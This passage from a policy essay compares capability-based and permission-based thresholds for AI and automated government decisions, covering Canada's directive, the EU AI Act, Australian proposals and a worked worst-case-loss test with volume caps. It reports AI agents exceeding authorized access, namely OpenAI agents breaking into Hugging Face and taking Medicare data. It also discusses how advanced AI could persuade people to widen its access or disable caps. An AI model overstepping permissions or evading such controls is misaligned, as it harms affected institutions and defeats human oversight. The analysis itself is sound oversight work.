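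| Fifty agencies do this and reuse one another's results | 50,000 | 30 | $2,000 | 50% | $15 million |

The harm grows 1,500-fold, but a test of the model's accuracy would give the same result each time.

Deliberate harm can grow in the same way. Suppose a criminal's AI agent can forge a convincing claim for $1,000. While clerks interview every applicant, perhaps one false claim a day is paid. If the agency starts approving complete online claims automatically, the same agent might get 2,000 a day paid, and the daily loss would rise from $1,000 to $2 million.

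Events at OpenAI in 2026 show how much a model's surroundings can matter. The company had not yet classed any model as Critical for cyberattacks when its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Much of its response limited what models could reach. It separated risky work from the internet, removed shared services that might be vulnerable, and reduced standing access rights. It also extended its monitoring, which had not covered every training run in which models used tools. OpenAI wants its revised policy to better reflect future models and "the environments in which they operate". It therefore seems to accept part of the criticism.

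### Do the policies measure the model or its setting?

The policies differ in what they measure. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares companies' thresholds for cyberattacks, mostly using 2025 versions of the policies. OpenAI's Critical level refers to a "tool-augmented model", so it covers a model with at least some equipment. Microsoft considers how much a model would help attackers with different levels of skill. Meta starts from outcomes, such as widespread economic damage from automated scams, and works back to the abilities that would make them possible.

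Jackson and colleagues conclude that many thresholds rely only on capability tests or narrow scenarios and have little connection to evidence about real attacks. They propose estimating risk with a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities that researchers can update with new evidence. For phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money), the network could combine an AI model's writing ability with the number of messages criminals send and the quality of email filters. If the filters got worse, the estimated risk would rise even if the AI model stayed the same.

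Stelling and colleagues found that companies often set thresholds using words such as "severe" without saying how anyone would measure them, and that all 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. They also note that safeguards may need updating when outside threats change, even if a model's abilities don't. They scored what companies had written down rather than what they did, and Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. It now labels its list "Capability or usage threshold", though most entries still describe abilities.

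### How far better testing and revision can help

Developers could test models with generous access to tools, so that the results would also apply to future settings. This should work fairly well for hacking, because testers can build a realistic network and let the model attack it. It works less well for institutions, because a tester in 2026 can't know which agencies will stop checking drafts in 2028, or how many will reuse one another's results.

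A safety margin would also help. If a company set its threshold at a tenth of the risk it was willing to accept, the margin would cover a tenfold increase in harm from changes in the setting. It would not cover the 1,500-fold increase in the example, and a margin large enough to do so might put ordinary models over the threshold.

The thresholds can also change. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and it publishes a risk report every three to six months. But the changes it listed for the last four versions mainly concerned weapons, AI research, and its own reporting and review. A much more capable or riskier model can trigger a new analysis between regular reports, but a government's decision to let an existing model approve payments would not.

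Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can classify a general-purpose model as a systemic risk even if it falls below the compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations, after considering its autonomy, the tools it can use and how many people use it. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users there have access to it. This presumption applies regardless of what those users let the model do, so a model that drafts emails for 10,000 firms would count the same as one that pays their bills.

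Some thresholds will also go out of date more slowly than others. Making a biological weapon still requires materials and laboratory work, even if more benefits offices automate their decisions. Institutions can also become safer. US exchanges introduced price bands and trading halts after 2010, so a selling program like the one in the flash crash would probably do less damage today. A threshold set for the 2010 market might therefore be too strict now.

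Anthropic's sabotage threshold is the most likely to go out of date, because it depends on how much people rely on an AI system and what they let it access. For now, Anthropic expects the threshold to apply mainly to AI systems used inside AI companies, where a developer can observe both reliance and access. Anthropic says it may later apply to systems in government. Anthropic would then need to know which agencies had given its models access to payments or records, and whether an official still had to approve each result.

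## Thresholds based on what a system is allowed to do

A government can also decide which systems need safeguards based on what institutions let them do. Such a rule would apply to a program that sends out debt demands whether it used a frontier model or simple arithmetic. Regulators would ask what job the program does, which accounts and records it can reach, and how much harm its mistakes could cause before somebody stopped it.

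### Access, permission and power

Stix and colleagues, who devised Apollo's scale for loss of control, also proposed a way to reduce the risk without first measuring a model's abilities. They pointed out that researchers don't agree on which abilities could lead to loss of control, how advanced each would have to be, or how several might combine. Researchers disagree, for instance, about whether a model would need to be able to copy itself. The framework therefore looks at the model's surroundings:

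- **Deployment context** is the job an AI system does and the setting it works in. An army could use the same model to transcribe old documents or to help choose targets, with very different risks.
- **Affordances** are the resources through which the system can affect the world, such as an email account or internet access.
- **Permissions** are authorizations to use those resources. A system might have access to a social media site, for example, but permission only to read posts.

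An organization using the framework first decides whether the context is high-stakes and whether a failure could spread to connected systems. It then asks whether the task requires each affordance, works out everything the affordance would make possible, and grants as few permissions as it can, which security engineers call the principle of least privilege. Stix and colleagues would rule out some uses, such as giving AI direct control of nuclear weapons.

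Robodebt's software needed access to tax and welfare records to find gaps between them, but it could have done this without permission to issue demands. The same calculation would then have produced a list for officers to check. However, the high-stakes settings that Stix and colleagues suggest are critical infrastructure, the military and AI research, where a failure could be severe and leave little time to react. Australian officials had years to react to Robodebt, so a government that wanted to use the framework for welfare would need its own definition of high stakes.

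In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader case for limiting access. They distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment, and argue that society should concentrate on keeping AI systems from gaining power. Measures such as audits, monitoring, circuit breakers and least privilege can help do this without stopping models from becoming more intelligent. They also doubt that developers can ensure safety through the model alone, because a model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the user wants it for marketing or phishing. Tests can also mislead people about what a model will do in practice. In slides published by the World Bank, Narayanan noted that AI can pass the bar exam but that a lawyer's job isn't to answer exam questions.

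Robodebt supports part of this argument, since its software had a lot of power and no intelligence. But it can't show how well the same controls would work on a very intelligent system. A reply called *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be correct, but calls the idea that people can control AI without technical breakthroughs "deeply wrong".

### Canada's questionnaire

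Canada already has a rule based on what a system is used for. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies to "any system, tool, or statistical model" that federal institutions use to make an administrative decision or a related assessment about a client. It would therefore cover income averaging like Robodebt's, even though such averaging would almost certainly not count as AI under EU law.

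Before a department starts using such a system, it has to complete a questionnaire and publish the results. The questionnaire, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about measures to reduce it, worth up to 77. The percentage of the 169 risk points that a system receives determines its level.

| Level | Score | Who may make the final decision | Whose approval the system needs |
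|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Software | Nobody's |
| II | 26–50% | Software | Nobody's |
| III | 51–75% | A person | The department's deputy head |
| IV | 76–100% | A person | The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

The last two columns follow the directive's 2023 text. The government amended the directive in 2025, but the level still affects how much human involvement a system requires. For example, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* describes a system that scored 30 points, or 18%, which put it at Level I.

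The score doesn't measure the worst possible harm. Questions about the decision and its impact are worth 60 points together, and a system that got all 60 but none of the other points would score 36%. That would put it at Level II, where software can decide alone. A real benefits system would gain more points for using personal data.

A department that earns at least 80% of the points for reducing risk can deduct 15% from its system's risk score. For a system with 95 points, that would lower the score from 56% to 48% and the level from III to II. A department that doesn't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score, which can make the system look safer than it would if the department knew the answer.

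### Rules that have yet to start

The EU AI Act uses a list instead of a score to decide which AI systems are high-risk. The list covers certain uses in areas such as education, hiring, policing, border control, credit and public benefits. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep logs and design the systems so that a person can override the results. The Act exempts systems that perform narrow or preparatory tasks and pose no significant risk, unless they profile people. Share trading isn't on the list, so these duties wouldn't have applied to Knight's router even if it had counted as AI.

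The duties were to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to December 2027 for the uses on the list and to August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery.

Australia's mandatory policy on its agencies' use of AI doesn't cover tools that work without AI, which account for most of the government's automated decisions, according to *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions* (Chaney, 2026). In July 2026 the government announced that the attorney-general would develop a framework for automated decisions by federal agencies (Carolino, 2026, *Australia lists consumer protection and a digital duty of care*). A public consultation on the idea had ended 18 months earlier (Attorney-General's Department, 2025, *Automated Decision-Making Reform*).

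OPC, the office that drafts federal bills, already gives some guidance to officials who prepare new laws. Its *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) lists "a large volume of inaccurate decisions made in a short period" as one of the risks. It also says that software needs express legal authority to make an administrative decision under legislation. That requirement wouldn't help people who receive a bad result from the aged care tool, because the Aged Care Rules already provide for the tool.

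Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill on 7 September 2026 that would require all federal agencies to assess the risks of automating a decision and to explain automated decisions to the people affected. For high-risk uses, staff would need the power to override the result. Chaney's policy paper suggests that a use could be high-risk if it greatly affects somebody's rights, is very complex or has little human oversight. A machine-written summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026) adds that the Commonwealth Ombudsman would be able to audit systems. The government had already agreed to a narrower fix for the aged care tool after a revolt in the Senate, but that fix covers only results that are "clearly incorrect", according to Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026).

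The bill was still before parliament in late November, and its prospects look poor. OPAX lists five other bills that Chaney has sponsored since 2023. Parliament has removed four from its agenda, and the fifth is still pending.

| Rule | What determines the safeguards | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive | A questionnaire score | In force |
| EU high-risk list | Whether the use is on the list | Duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
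| Australian government framework | Not yet settled | In development |
| Chaney's bill | A risk assessment of each use | Before parliament |

### A worked test

The model of harm from error can provide a simpler trigger than a questionnaire. Instead of estimating how often a system will be wrong, a regulator could assume that every result is wrong until somebody notices. This may seem extreme, but it is roughly what happens when a designer misreads a rule that applies to every case. The calculation is:

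worst-case loss = decisions per day × days until detected × largest loss per decision × share staff let through × share that can't be undone

In the table, a welfare agency's software issues debt demands, and a company's AI agent pays its suppliers. The figures are invented except for the 90 days, which is how long people may wait for a review of an automated aged care decision, according to Chaney.

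| | Debt software | Payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions per day | 3,000 | 200 |
| Days until somebody detects the fault | 90 | 3 |
| Largest loss per decision | $2,000 | $10,000 |
| Share of wrong results that staff let through | 100%; no override | 100%; nobody approves payments |
| Share of the loss that can't be undone | 20% | 90% |
| **Worst-case loss** | **$108 million** | **$5.4 million** |
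| Cap on results that nobody has checked | 1,000 demands | 20 payments |
| **Worst-case loss with the cap** | **$400,000** | **$180,000** |

If the law required safeguards above $1 million, both systems would need them, and both would fall below that threshold once they had a cap. A frontier model that only drafted letters for officials to rewrite would score close to zero.

The cap limits the loss even if nobody complains for months, because it stops the system until staff have checked a sample. A daily limit would be weaker, since 100 demands a day for 90 days could still do $3.6 million of damage. Letting officers override the system would help even less if they caught only half of the mistakes, because the worst case would still be $54 million.

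The cap depends on the check finding the fault. If every demand is wrong, staff will find the fault in the first file they reread. If only 1% are wrong, a random sample of 100 files has a 37% chance of missing the fault, but each batch of 1,000 demands then does only about $4,000 of lasting damage. At 3,000 demands a day, staff would have to reread 300 files a day. The agency could reduce the sample after enough batches had passed the check.

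The calculation for the payment agent uses the largest payment the bank allows, because an agent that makes a mistake or has a bad goal might not stick to the usual amounts. A cap of 20 payments still lets the agent send $20 million if each payment can be $1 million.

A cap can also do harm by delaying decisions that people are waiting for. A delayed benefit might leave somebody without rent money, whereas a delayed debt demand hurts nobody. An agency could cap only refusals and demands, though it would then need another way to check approvals for fraud. The dollar figures leave out illness and suicide, so a regulator might set a lower limit for systems that bill poor people.

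### Whether human reviewers catch mistakes

Canada's higher levels, the EU's list and Chaney's bill all rely on people to catch bad results. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies of this kind and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. He also warned that human oversight can make a faulty system seem acceptable and shift the blame to the staff who work with it. He proposed requiring agencies to show that oversight works before they rely on it.

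In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested this problem with 27 radiologists, who each read 50 breast scans with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. Experience helped, but the most experienced radiologists' accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

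Other studies are more encouraging. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, describes three experiments in the Netherlands, one with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. The civil servants took part soon after the childcare benefits scandal, which may have made them more careful. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues studied staff who screened calls about child abuse in Pennsylvania. A software fault had given some cases the wrong risk score, and staff were less likely to follow those scores than correct ones.

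The child abuse screeners had information besides the score, including what the caller had told them. Reviewers can do much less if they see only the result. Andrews describes a mother in Connecticut whose landlord refused to let her disabled son move in because of an automated screening tool that gave no reasons. The tool had picked up a dropped shoplifting charge from before the accident that left him unable to walk or talk. He spent a year longer in a nursing home than he needed to. A reviewer who could see the charge might have helped him, though a volume cap wouldn't have.

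An agency can measure how often its reviewers approve wrong results. It could add 50 deliberately wrong results to their normal work, without letting any take effect, and count how many they approve. If they approve 40, the agency should use 80% in the calculation as the share of wrong results that staff let through. An appeal should count as a correction only if somebody can change the result. According to Chaney, in the planned system for Australian disability support, even a tribunal could only order a new assessment, which staff would then enter into the same program.

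### Harmless systems and divided ones

A rule that covers every formula would also cover many harmless programs. One of Chaney's examples of automated decision-making is software that pays a Medicare rebate after a doctor's visit. If a government had 2,000 such programs and each assessment took 40 hours, the work would occupy about 45 people for a year, and much of it would produce documents that nobody needed.

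The worked test could reduce this burden because it needs only five numbers, which an agency should already know. A program that makes 50 decisions a day, each worth at most $20, would take at least 1,000 days to lose $1 million, so the agency could record the figures and stop there. If an agency doesn't know how long a fault would take to detect, the test should default to a long time. This would reverse the Canadian rule for unknown answers and give the agency a reason to find out.

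Agencies and companies could also try to stay under a limit by splitting one system into several. The debt agency could run ten copies of its software, each with its own cap of 1,000 demands, and the worst case would rise from $400,000 to $4 million. Or it could claim that one program only calculates a figure and another only prints letters, so neither makes a decision. Canada has partly closed the second loophole. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers systems that support a decision as well as those that make one.

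To prevent the first trick, a regulator can apply the limit to everything done under one institution's authority, much as a broker is responsible under the market access rule for all orders sent under its code. This is harder with AI agents that belong to many users. If a million people each have an agent that can spend $500, no single account looks dangerous, but one fault in the shared model could put $500 million at risk. Only the developer could add up those accounts, so it would have to be given that duty.

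### Access that nobody granted

All these calculations assume that a system does only what its permissions allow, but AI agents sometimes go further. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reported that on 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent took information without authorization from a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was working on a health research task, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). OpenAI didn't tell the Australian government until September.

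The research task involved no payments and no decisions about people, so the worked test would have scored the agent near zero. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the direct effects were minor but that a similar incident elsewhere might be more serious. The case doesn't show that agents can get past any barrier.

Stix and colleagues acknowledge that limits on access may not hold. They think much more advanced AI systems might persuade people to grant them more access, or get around the limits by themselves. They also expect competition to push organizations to grant more access willingly, because a tightly restricted system is less useful.

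Some dangers require hardly any access. A model that can only answer questions could still help somebody make a biological weapon, and limiting its payments or logins would not prevent that. Regulators therefore still need capability thresholds, both to identify models with dangerous knowledge and to decide how far they can trust a list of permissions.

The two kinds of threshold could work together like this:

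| | Can't cause large losses with the access it has | Could cause large losses with the access it has |
|---|---|---|
| **Below the capability threshold** | Record the system and its permissions | Cap the volume, check samples and let staff override |
| **Above the capability threshold** | Isolate and monitor the model, and restrict dangerous answers | Apply both sets of safeguards, or don't deploy it |

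The result of a capability test could also change the figures in the worked test. The payment agent's worst case is $180,000 only if it can't alter the cap. If the model is good enough at hacking to switch off the cap, the worst case is at least $5.4 million, and if it can also raise the $10,000 payment limit, the company could lose its whole bank balance. The company should then calculate the loss from everything such a model might reach. It should also have the bank enforce the cap on separate computers, since an instruction to the agent can fail, as Summer Yue's did.

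Australia may end up with both kinds of rule. After the Medicare incident, the government announced a regulator to enforce safety standards for frontier AI companies. The regulator could penalize companies for breaching security duties, refusing independent checks of their models or failing to report incidents quickly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The standards would apply to the most advanced models, while the attorney-general's framework would cover agencies' automated decisions. Neither the standards nor the framework is law yet.

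The combination would work only if developers and the institutions that use their models shared information. A developer that finds its model can break into secure systems should tell every agency that has given the model access to payments or records. An agency that lets a model approve payments should tell the developer, who may have tested the model on the assumption that a person would approve them. Canada already requires departments to update an assessment when a system's functions or scope change, and it could also require an update when there is a new result from a capability test.
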